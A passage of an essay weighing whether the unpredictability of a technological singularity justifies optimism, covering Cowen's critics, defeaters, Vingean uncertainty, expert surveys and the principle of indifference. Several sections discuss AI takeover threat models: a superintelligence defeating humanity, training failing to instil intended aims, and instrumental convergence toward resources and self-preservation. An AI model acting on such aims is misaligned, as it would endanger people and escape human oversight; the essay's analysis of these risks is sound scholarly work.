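Alexander is less fair about what Cowen wrote. He inserts his own words, "Therefore, it'll be fine", between two quotations from Cowen's Marginal Revolution post. At that point in the post, Cowen recommends agnosticism and promises nothing about the outcome, so his argument may be more defensible than the fallacy.

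### Unpredictability as a reply to forecasts of doom

On the most charitable reading, Cowen uses unpredictability to remove reasons for expecting a terrible outcome, not to provide a reason for expecting a good one. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat an argument. Suppose a gallery visitor sees a vase that looks red and concludes that it is red. If the potter then says that the vase is white, the visitor has a reason to believe that it isn't red. Pollock called this a *rebutting* defeater. If the visitor learns instead that a red lamp is shining on the vase, that is an *undercutting* defeater. The vase may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so, because a white vase would look the same under the lamp. The visitor is left with whatever they would have guessed about the colour before looking.

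Cowen's suggestion that destruction is easier to describe than creation works like the red lamp. If he is right, stories of doom would sound convincing whether or not doom was coming. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Forecasts of extinction depend on an ability to foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology.
2. Nobody has that ability.
3. So those forecasts are no reason to expect extinction.
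4. So the probability of extinction is whatever it was before anyone made them.
5. That probability was low.
6. So extinction is unlikely.

The first four steps are reasonable and don't commit the safe uncertainty fallacy. The fifth is a bridge premise that the earlier steps don't support. The conclusion is also weaker than the one optimists want. Even if extinction is unlikely, the outcome may not be very good, because people could survive in a mediocre or miserable world. Predicting a very good outcome requires another forecast, which is also undermined if we can't foresee long-term effects.

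In a passage-by-passage reply to Cowen's post, Mowshowitz disputed the first step. He said his main worry comes from a general expectation that minds much more capable than humans will end up in control of the future, not from a long chain of predictions. He compared this to someone who saw early humans master fire and predicted that they would multiply and dominate the Earth, at the expense of much that other animals value. That person would have been right without foreseeing the details of human history. If the comparison holds, ignorance of the details weakens Mowshowitz's pessimism no more than it weakens a general optimism. He also objected to treating a risk that nobody can specify precisely as if it were close to zero.

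### How much an unreliable argument should count

An argument can be doubtful without being worthless. Let $p$ be the prior probability of an existential catastrophe, let $a$ be the probability that a person would accept after taking some argument for doom at face value, and let $r$ be the chance that arguments of that kind are reliable. If an unreliable argument is no evidence either way, the overall probability is

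$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot p.$$

Take a prior of 2%, an argument that would raise it to 50%, and a 20% chance that such arguments are reliable. These figures are only for illustration. The result is

$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 10\% + 1.6\% = 11.6\%.$$

Doubt about the argument has brought the figure down from 50%, but it is still almost six times the prior. With a prior of 30%, the same argument and the same doubt give $10\% + 24\% = 34\%$. Other degrees of doubt give these results:

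| Chance that the argument is reliable | Result with a 2% prior | Result with a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 31% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 34% |
| 50% | 26% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The two columns are furthest apart in the top row, where unpredictability leaves the argument with no weight and people rely only on their priors. So two people can agree entirely with Cowen that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and still disagree about the risk by a factor of fifteen.

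The table also shows that to keep the result below 3%, a person with a 2% prior must undercut the argument until it has no more than about a 2% chance of being reliable. Such a confident judgement fits poorly with an attitude called radical agnosticism.

The formula also applies to reassuring arguments. Suppose someone with a 30% prior hears an argument that would lower their estimate of the risk to 5%, then decides that arguments of this kind have only a 20% chance of being reliable. Their estimate goes back up to $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 25\%$. Agnosticism pulls both alarmed and reassured people back towards their own priors, so it makes the reassured people more worried.

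### Evidence about who can forecast AI

Whether such arguments are likely to be reliable depends partly on track record, and Cowen's critics have pointed to his. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), written just after he debated Cowen at a conference of Cowen's grant programme, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI will in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made. But he agrees with Cowen that the good will probably outweigh the bad by a wide margin, and he puts little weight on any specific scenario.

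But Aschenbrenner recalls that a year earlier Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI, had said that AGI could come soon. Cowen had replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and, in Aschenbrenner's paraphrase, that nobody could ever predict such a thing. AI then advanced very quickly, and Cowen changed his mind. Several people who had expected this advance had also left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Aschenbrenner is therefore a little sceptical of Cowen's newer claim that nobody can predict existential risk from AI, saying he has "heard that before".

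This is good evidence that Cowen once underestimated how much could be predicted, but weaker evidence that the people who foresaw rapid progress can also foresee disaster. They could extend measured trends in how AI systems improve with more computing power and data, but there is no such trend for what a superhuman system would do once people could no longer control it. Their success is a reason to give their warnings more weight than Cowen does, though it does not determine how much more.

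Aschenbrenner has another argument, which doesn't depend on anyone having forecast successfully. If the people building nuclear weapons said they weren't confident they could control them, he argues, nobody would be comforted that the exact course of an accident was impossible to predict. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years. He is optimistic because he believes people can solve the problem of control if they work on it, so his optimism comes from a forecast about human competence and not from ignorance about the future.

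Cowen has offered evidence on the other side. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution a few weeks after the post Alexander attacked, he described asking OpenAI's GPT-4 model for the leading refereed paper that uses a formal model to show a fairly high risk from AGI. He took its answer to mean that no such paper existed. He had also asked people who ought to know, without getting a concrete answer. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model how it would happen, but he added that none of this meant the claims about extreme risk were wrong. His argument is undercutting in Pollock's sense, because it attacks the support for a conclusion and leaves the conclusion open.

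How much a missing paper matters depends on how likely a sound argument was to produce one. Suppose sound arguments for doom had a 50% chance of leading to such a paper by 2023, and unsound ones had a 10% chance. Its absence would then lower the chance that the arguments are reliable from 20% to about 12%. With a 2% prior, the risk would fall from 11.6% to about 7.9%, which is still far above the prior.

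Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in the comments on Cowen's blog. He agreed that people worried about AI should have written more formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made their case. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show that dangerous, power-seeking AI was a credible hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would want to investigate it urgently whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. Someone who doubts all the precise figures, including Cowen's, could still accept Ngo's position.

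### What Cowen has said since

Cowen's recorded response to his critics does not answer the logical objection. According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not applied historical analysis or addressed his argument about China. Rivalry with China may be a reason to build AI quickly, but it is not evidence that the result will be good. A favourable reading of history would be evidence, but it is a bridge premise, so if Cowen's case rests on history, unpredictability alone is not enough to support it.

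Cowen has mostly left the burden of proof with people who fear AI. According to the episode description reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argues that people who fear destruction by AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain. Demanding a more convincing case makes sense for someone whose prior is 2%, but someone whose prior is 30% could just as reasonably demand one from people who think AI is safe.

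*The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that Cowen had been challenging people worried about AI to offer a different kind of proof, by making predictions that someone could invest on. Matthew Yglesias, a political journalist, answered that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic about AI companies, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, had paid off well. Those profits show that worried people could foresee the industry's growth. They are little evidence either way about extinction, which is hard to bet on because anyone who correctly predicted it could not collect.

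In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to Google DeepMind in July 2026, Cowen (2026) later discussed how AI might displace the well-educated professionals who run much of business and politics in cities such as London. He said people should be "broadly agnostic" about any change that big, and added: "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried. Things can always get worse."

In 2023 agnosticism was Cowen's reason for not being impressed by the risk of extinction, but in this talk it is a reason for concern. The two positions are consistent, because the talk is about social and political upheaval and not the end of humanity. Still, the change illustrates the substitution test. Agnosticism is worrying in the talk because Cowen also remarks that "things feel pretty good now", which suggests that a large, unpredictable change could make them much worse. Later in the talk he says that strong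 AI is still likely to be good on balance, and he needs a separate reason for that too.

### Four premises that could fill the gap

Optimists mostly fill the gap with one of four claims, and unpredictability plays a different part in each.

- *The prior risk is low.* Unpredictability helps here by weakening arguments that would raise the figure, but it can't supply the low figure itself. Cowen had a separate reason for one. In Marginal Revolution's *AGI risk and Austrian subjectivism* (2023), written the month before his main post, he traced his scepticism partly to the Austrian school of economics, which emphasises people's subjective points of view. He did not think that AI would ever acquire an inner voice or a point of view of that kind. This is itself a long-range forecast about AI, so his agnosticism should apply to it too.
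- *Unforeseen changes have a good historical record.* Cowen's examples of fire and printing belong here. This is the only one of the four premises in which unpredictability counts directly towards a good outcome, because it is what the singularity is supposed to have in common with the earlier changes.
- *Intelligence tends towards the good.* Yudkowsky relied on this in 1998. Unpredictability contributes nothing to the argument except an excuse for not describing the good outcome in detail.
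- *The possible gains are larger than the possible losses.* Here an optimist can admit that a bad outcome may be more likely than a good one. With a 40% chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 60% chance of losing 2, the average result is a gain of 2.8, although a loss is the likelier outcome. The premise may therefore justify taking the gamble, but it doesn't justify the belief that things will turn out well.

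## How much about the aftermath can be forecast?

In Hanson's 1998 debate, commentators criticized Vinge's essay most for its claim that nobody can forecast what follows a singularity. People in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as clever as a human, but Vinge noticed that these commentators objected more often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

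### Critics of the opaque wall

Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim. If it is true, people know little about the post-singularity world and have no way of learning more. They would then have no reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good result, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help. The claim could still be true, but anyone who works on making superintelligence safe, or recommends such work, has already rejected strong unpredictability.

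Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought economics could be used to predict some of their behaviour. His most important forecast concerned values. Superintelligences would have the technology to make the world fit their values, and people could influence those values because they would build the first superintelligences. He pictured the future as a set of tracks, one for each value that influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Once on a track, the world would move towards a state containing as much of that value as possible. A forecaster who couldn't tell which track the world would take could still narrow the possible outcomes to a fairly short list.

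The list is short only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom granted that a serious mistake could produce some other aim. His only objection to the idea of a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn matter into park benches was that he could not imagine why anyone would build it. In 2026 companies still shape their models' behaviour with imperfect training methods, so an aim that nobody chose is harder to dismiss than it seemed in 1998. Bostrom's more general point, which doesn't depend on the builders' skill, is that someone who knows what the most powerful agents want can predict a good deal about the world they will make.

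Hanson criticized the comparison with goldfish. Vinge had treated understanding as a series of levels, with no creature able to understand anything a few levels above its own. Hanson thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. A goldfish can't understand people because it has no abstract ideas. People have language, logic and several sciences of the mind, which they can apply to minds more capable than their own, and a group of people can understand things that no single member does. Hanson therefore thought our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual," without a sharp horizon.

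A participant in the mailing-list discussion that accompanied the debate argued that a creature can make predictions about something it doesn't understand. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals, and this works reasonably well with people too. Humans might be able to make similarly crude but useful predictions about posthuman minds.

Mathematicians have recently had some experience of Hanson's question. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated mathematical results. One was a method for multiplying large numbers, based on an algorithm that the mathematician David Harvey had helped to invent. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) reports that he tried to read the paper and soon gave up. He then questioned Anthropic's Claude Fable model about it for two weeks and understood a small fraction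 of the argument, while the model seemed to take in the whole paper within minutes. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a similar experience with a proof of a conjecture she had worked on for much of her career. She called its central construction "some alien craziness", according to *The Mathocalypse* by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026).

Both cases support Hanson more than Vinge, though not completely. The machine's ideas were strange, but a patient expert could learn some of them when another machine explained them. Understanding also took far longer than discovery, so people might always be behind in a world where such machines made most of the decisions. Yet Moshkovitz knew exactly what the proof established before she could follow it.

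Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also took part in the 1998 debate, argued that predicting usually means giving different probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured him. By this standard, strong unpredictability requires that no evidence favours any post-singularity future over any other, which would be very hard to show. Nielsen was less confident about forecasting social, political and economic institutions, because people do this badly even within their own society.

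Vinge retreated in his replies from "unknowable" to merely harder to understand, and said that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He also described a superhuman mind that people might partly understand. Most human thinking is unconscious, and the conscious part works with what the rest supplies. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's but a far larger unconscious one, and would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge added that if the transition is slow, speculating about what superhuman minds would be like is "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if some speculations are better than others.

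### Limits that bind any mind

Nielsen suggested starting with what no mind can do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Physicists have no evidence that either is possible and good reasons to think neither is. If they are right, a superintelligence on Earth could not affect a star a hundred light years away in less than a hundred years. People can discover new limits without new physics. In 1982 researchers used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

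Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Theorists have proved that no deterministic algorithm, meaning one that makes no random choices, can always solve it efficiently. Nielsen overstated this result when he said it also covered quantum computers. In 1998 nobody had even ruled out an efficient algorithm for an ordinary computer that makes random choices.

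Vinge accepted Nielsen's general point. He recalled suggesting somewhere, perhaps through a fictional character, that after the singularity any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable. But he agreed that Nielsen's examples were clear goals that would remain out of reach.

Since then, the difference between a limit that someone has proved and one that experts merely believe in has become very important. Multiplication is a good example. The method children learn at school takes about $n^2$ steps for two numbers of $n$ digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the work could be cut to about $n \log n$ steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, confirmed this half a century later. According to Harvey, mathematicians widely believed that no method could do better. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026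 does better, with a number of steps that grows as

$$n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}, \quad \varepsilon = 2^{-182}.$$

For numbers with a trillion binary digits, and ignoring constant factors, the saving is about six parts in $10^{55}$, too small for anyone ever to notice on a computer. But Harvey calls the improvement enormous by the standards of the subject, because for large enough $n$ it exceeds all the savings made since 1971. It also shows that $n \log n$ is not a limit.

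A very small improvement can quickly lead to larger ones. The same release contained a similarly tiny improvement for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method dates from 1965 and takes about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. On 24 November OpenAI proved that about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations are enough. For a million samples, again ignoring constant factors, this would cut the count from about 20 million to about 4.5 million. OpenAI also proved that no method of the same kind can do substantially better, and a computer has checked the proof. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that this limit applies to linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. A machine that used other operations might be able to do better.

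Experts have also made the opposite mistake of believing in possibilities that don't exist. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices (grids of numbers) takes about $n^3$ operations by the obvious method. Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and many theorists came to believe that the exponent could be brought arbitrarily close to 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes this as a long-standing conjecture that matrices can be multiplied almost as fast as people can write down their entries. OpenAI has now proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2, though he was sceptical because he saw no strong argument on either side.

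Such beliefs often depend partly on what looks tidy. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) discusses a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. In 1976 two researchers independently found efficient methods that never give a route more than 1.5 times the shortest possible length. Some people thought no efficient method could guarantee better, partly because 1.5 is a "pretty number". In 2020 another group lowered the bound by $1/10^{36}$. Nobody thinks the new figure is the true limit, and one member of that group guesses that the limit is 4/3, which is also a pretty number.

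Expert belief is still useful evidence despite these surprises. Harvey notes that most of the results in the October release "were at least supposed to be true". In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a long-suspected limit on calculating the permanent of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that theorists had treated this conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in the field. So a limit that experts believe in but haven't proved is decent evidence about what a superintelligence could do, though weaker evidence than a theorem.

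Disproving a theoretical limit may also change very little about what machines can do in practice. In late October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles about setting switches to obey a list of rules. With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ settings, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth in the time needed for the hardest puzzles. Computer scientists had used it for decades to argue that other problems were hard, and those arguments now lack a foundation. Yet Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ switches and rules. The observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle on which this algorithm would help.

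All this is knowledge about the post-singularity world, so strong unpredictability is false. But it doesn't help much in predicting whether that world will be good. A superintelligence that can't signal faster than light could still cure every disease or kill everyone. Limits can rule out hopes or fears that would require breaking them, but very good and very bad futures both remain possible.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

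In chess, a player can sometimes predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict her opponent's moves. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. An ordinary club player facing it couldn't predict all its moves, because if she could, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. But she could predict with great confidence that she would lose.

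*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI safety, uses that term, after Vinge, for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. Like the *Event Horizon Thesis*, the entry starts from the fact that an agent's exact actions become harder to predict as it becomes more capable, but it adds that the final result becomes easier to predict.

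The Elo system, which rates chess players from their results, puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

| Rating advantage | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The weaker player finds the moves harder to guess further down the table, but the uncertainty about who will win almost disappears.

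Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what this confidence consists of when we don't know the moves. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same next move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of how the game will end. Similarly, a passenger being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city doesn't know which way the driver will turn at any junction, but would bet heavily on arriving. To make that bet, she needs to know that the driver wants to get her there, can plan a route and knows the city.

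Unpredictable moves alone would not justify this confidence. An opponent who chooses legal moves at random is also impossible to predict, and almost anyone who knows the rules can beat him. Arbital describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, the club player writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

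Her uncertainty has a different source in each game. Suppose that on every turn she gives a 5% chance to moves that are in fact blunders. RandomBlue makes such a move 5% of the time, so its chance of avoiding them all over 40 moves is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. Deep Blue avoids them nearly every time, so the 5% reflects only her failure to see that they are bad. If Deep Blue makes a move she had thought very unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and she should become more pessimistic, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered if it makes such a move.

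A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people can also predict where a pinball will end up without predicting its bounces, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that if someone blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. A driver going to the airport, however, looks for another route when a road is closed. This ability to reach the same end by a different route makes the result predictable even when the steps aren't.

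Vingean uncertainty is therefore a form of weak unpredictability, and it is compatible with a confident forecast that the agent will achieve its goal. But predicting the outcome this way requires knowing what the goal is. The club player can predict the result because she knows that Deep Blue was built to win. If its programmers had built it to lose, its moves would be just as hard for her to guess, and she should expect the opposite result.

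Applied to a singularity, this makes the missing premise very specific. Let $c$ be the probability that a superintelligence gets what it aims at, let $a$ be the probability that its aims, if achieved, would be good for people, and let $g$ be the probability of a good outcome if it fails. Then

$$P(\text{good}) = c \cdot a + (1-c) \cdot g.$$

Suppose $g$ is 50%. If the machine is only moderately capable, with $c = 50\%$, then raising $a$ from 10% to 90% raises the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 70%. If $c = 99\%$, the same change raises it from about 10% to about 90%. The more capable the machine, the more the outcome depends on its aims. Someone who argues that we have much to look forward to because superintelligence will be astonishingly powerful has only given a reason to expect an extreme result, which could be good or bad.

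### The same reasoning as a forecast of disaster

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, use this structure to reach the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". How a superintelligence would defeat humanity is a hard call, and they don't claim to know. They offer their detailed story about an AI called Sable as an illustration, not a prediction. They think it is an easy call that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, like predicting the result of a game against a strong chess program.

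An AI's victory would be fatal to humanity only if its aims left no room for people. The book's further premise is that present training methods can't reliably give an AI the aims its makers intend, and that very few of the aims it might acquire instead would keep humanity alive. Without that premise, the chess comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares no more than it supports an optimist. Their conclusion follows if the premise is true and a superintelligence would be as dominant in the world as an engine is on a chessboard, but critics have doubted both.

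Chess reveals differences in ability unusually clearly because both players can see the whole board, the rules never change and there is no luck. If a coin toss settled half of all games, a player with an 800-point advantage would score about 0.75 instead of 0.99. Much of the real world is also chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, as they might in a weather forecast, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. Intelligence doesn't remove this limit, so a plan that depends on distant consequences could fail no matter who made it.

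But an agent that can keep correcting its course doesn't always need to see far ahead. Another comment on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather or how many people will come in, because it reacts to the temperature as it changes. So chaos is a stronger objection to a single elaborate plan with no second chance than to an agent that already has a lot of power and uses it continually. The thermostat works only if the heater is strong enough, and a superintelligence's success would similarly depend on how much it could control while people could still stop it.

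Another objection is that the outcome might be hard to predict if there are many superintelligences with conflicting aims, since they can't all get what they want. Similarly, when two equally strong chess programs play each other, each has an expected score of 0.50, and a human spectator can't predict the winner. An observer would have to predict the results of competition and bargaining, and Bostrom thought economics might help with this. A world with many superintelligences need not be safer. In his replies, Vinge imagined two countries racing to build military superintelligences, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. The race would speed up until both sides were taking enormous risks in its final hours, and he thought this "might be a real extinction event."

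The objection I find hardest to set aside is that a future AI may not have clear aims.

 

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Companies instead train language models on large amounts of text and then on feedback, and the resulting model may behave differently in different situations without pursuing one goal across all of them. Vingean uncertainty supports neither a hopeful nor a fearful forecast for such a system. Arbital argues that some things are predictable even when the goal is unknown. People who found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, one might expect a superintelligence with almost any large ambition to acquire energy and materials. This still assumes that it has some ambition, and the prediction is clearer about what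 the superintelligence would gather than about what would happen to people.

The range of possible actions also matters. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program is superhuman at chess and can do nothing else. The 2025 book's forecast is about a machine without that limit, so chess illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show whether anyone will build a machine to which it applies.

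### What experts expect

Many AI researchers assign probabilities to good and bad outcomes, which they could not sensibly do if they accepted strong unpredictability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They responded in late 2023, before most of the recent progress, and about 15% of the people invited took part.

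In one question, respondents supposed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures. Even among those who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, and 59% of those who leaned towards bad outcomes gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

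The answers also depended on the wording. Respondents asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 5%. Others, asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Differences of a few percentage points in such surveys therefore mean very little. The wide spread between individuals is more informative, since it shows that people who know how to build AI can still have very different expectations about its outcome.

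In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of these, 56% expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the general public. Pew did not ask for probabilities, so an expert could answer "positive" and still believe there was a 10% chance of catastrophe.

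Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts to look for the source of the disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may be unable to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out, and we can't tell which from a survey taken at a single moment.

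## What probability does ignorance give to a good outcome?

Someone who distrusts all these expert forecasts may still want a probability that the world after a singularity will be good. Suppose people know nothing about whether it will be. The traditional way to turn such ignorance into a probability is the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The mathematician James Bernoulli introduced the rule, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921).

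The rule works well in simple cases. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines someone about to flip a coin you know nothing about. It may be biased, but you have no more reason to expect heads than tails, so any probability except 1/2 seems arbitrary. By the same reasoning, a good outcome and a bad outcome of the singularity each get a probability of 1/2. That is too low for an optimist, and the figure changes if you describe the possibilities differently.

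### Why the answer depends on the list

| How someone divides the future | What the principle gives |
|---|---|
| Good; bad | Good: 1/2 |
| Very good; middling; very bad | Very good: 1/3 |
| Nine kinds of flourishing; extinction | Flourishing: 9/10 |
| Flourishing; nine ways of dying out | Flourishing: 1/10 |
| A hundred scenarios, one of them extinction | Extinction: 1/100 |

The people who wrote these lists may all know the same things about the future. If a list has $n$ entries and $k$ of them are good, the principle gives a good outcome a probability of $k/n$, so anyone can get any fraction they like by choosing the list. Philosophers call this defect *partition dependence*, where a partition is a division of the possibilities into entries that don't overlap.

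Keynes gave an example in which the probabilities assigned from ignorance depend on how the possibilities are divided. A person who has no idea how big any country is considers a stranger as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. The stranger is then twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if the person starts with "the British Isles" and "France" as the two possibilities, they get equal probabilities.

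In his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen, Alexander used a thought experiment to criticize the hundred-scenario count. Astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, or buy uranium for their reactor and leave. They might be missionaries, they might thrive at 800°F and be on their way to Venus, or they might have died long ago. Someone could list a hundred such possibilities, only one of which is "the aliens kill all humans," and conclude that the danger is only 1%. Listing more than two hundred would put it below 0.5%.

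Alexander objects that the count assumes all the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely. He asks whether aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years should count as one scenario, just as aliens who want to study us do. One could also split the fatal scenario into several, in which the aliens kill everyone in a war, through a disease they don't know they carry, or by accident while parking. Each added scenario would raise the estimated danger.

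Alexander was guessing at what Cowen meant by calling every possible future "distant". Cowen is right that any one detailed story about the future is unlikely, but many different stories end in extinction. If 200 mutually exclusive stories end in extinction, and each has a probability of 0.1%, the probability of extinction is 20%.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement ("are bloxors greeblic?"), you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different estimate has to present a specific case for it.

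The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons proposed almost the same thing in the nineteenth century. He gave a probability of 1/2 to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", because he thought no other figure was reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also give 1/2 to the statement that a Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube. He also asked whether people who know no Arabic should think every Arabic statement is as likely to be true as false.

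Keynes showed that giving a probability of 1/2 to every statement you have no evidence about can lead to a contradiction. If you haven't seen a book, you have no evidence about whether its cover is red, so "it is red" gets 1/2. But so do "it is black" and "it is blue". At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, yet here they add up to 3/2. The same happens if you ask separately whether the singularity's outcome will be very good, middling or very bad.

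Another of his examples leads to an even stranger result when applied to the future. Let $G$ be the claim that the outcome is very good, and let $L$ be the claim that it lasts at least a million years. If the rule gives 1/2 both to $G$ and to "$G$ and $L$", then

$$P(L \mid G) = \frac{P(G \text{ and } L)}{P(G)} = \frac{1/2}{1/2} = 1.$$

So a person who knows nothing about the future could be certain that if it is very good, it will last a million years.

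Alexander could reply that none of these cases involves total uncertainty. Anyone who understands "very good" and "middling" knows that an outcome can't be both, whereas nobody knows anything about bloxors. The rule may then still hold for nonsense words, but it doesn't apply to the singularity. His demand for a specific case is more useful. He reached his own 33% estimate for extinction by thinking about AI, and didn't present it as a product of ignorance. Someone who says 50% needs a case too, because that figure depends on dividing the future into two possibilities.

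### Is there a right way to divide the possibilities?

Always using the most detailed list of possibilities does not save the principle. The philosopher of science John Norton tests this approach in *Problems for Probability* with two coins on display. If you count the heads, there are three possibilities (none, one or two), so two heads gets a probability of 1/3. If you list what each coin shows, there are four, so two heads gets 1/4. The more detailed list gives the right probability for fairly tossed coins, but only because of how tossing works. A collector who displays two rare coins probably wants visitors to see both sides, so one head and one tail is by far the most likely arrangement.

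When a quantity varies continuously, there is no most detailed list of possibilities. Suppose people know only that after the singularity a person will have to work between one and four hours to earn a day's necessities, and they call the outcome good if it takes less than two. If the true figure is equally likely to fall in each hour of that range, the probability of a good outcome is 1/3. But they could instead measure how many days' necessities an hour of work will buy, which would be between 1/4 and 1. The good outcomes are then those above 1/2, which make up two thirds of the range, so if equal parts of this range are equally likely, the probability is 2/3. Keynes, following Johannes von Kries, found the same contradiction between a substance's density and the volume of a given mass of it.

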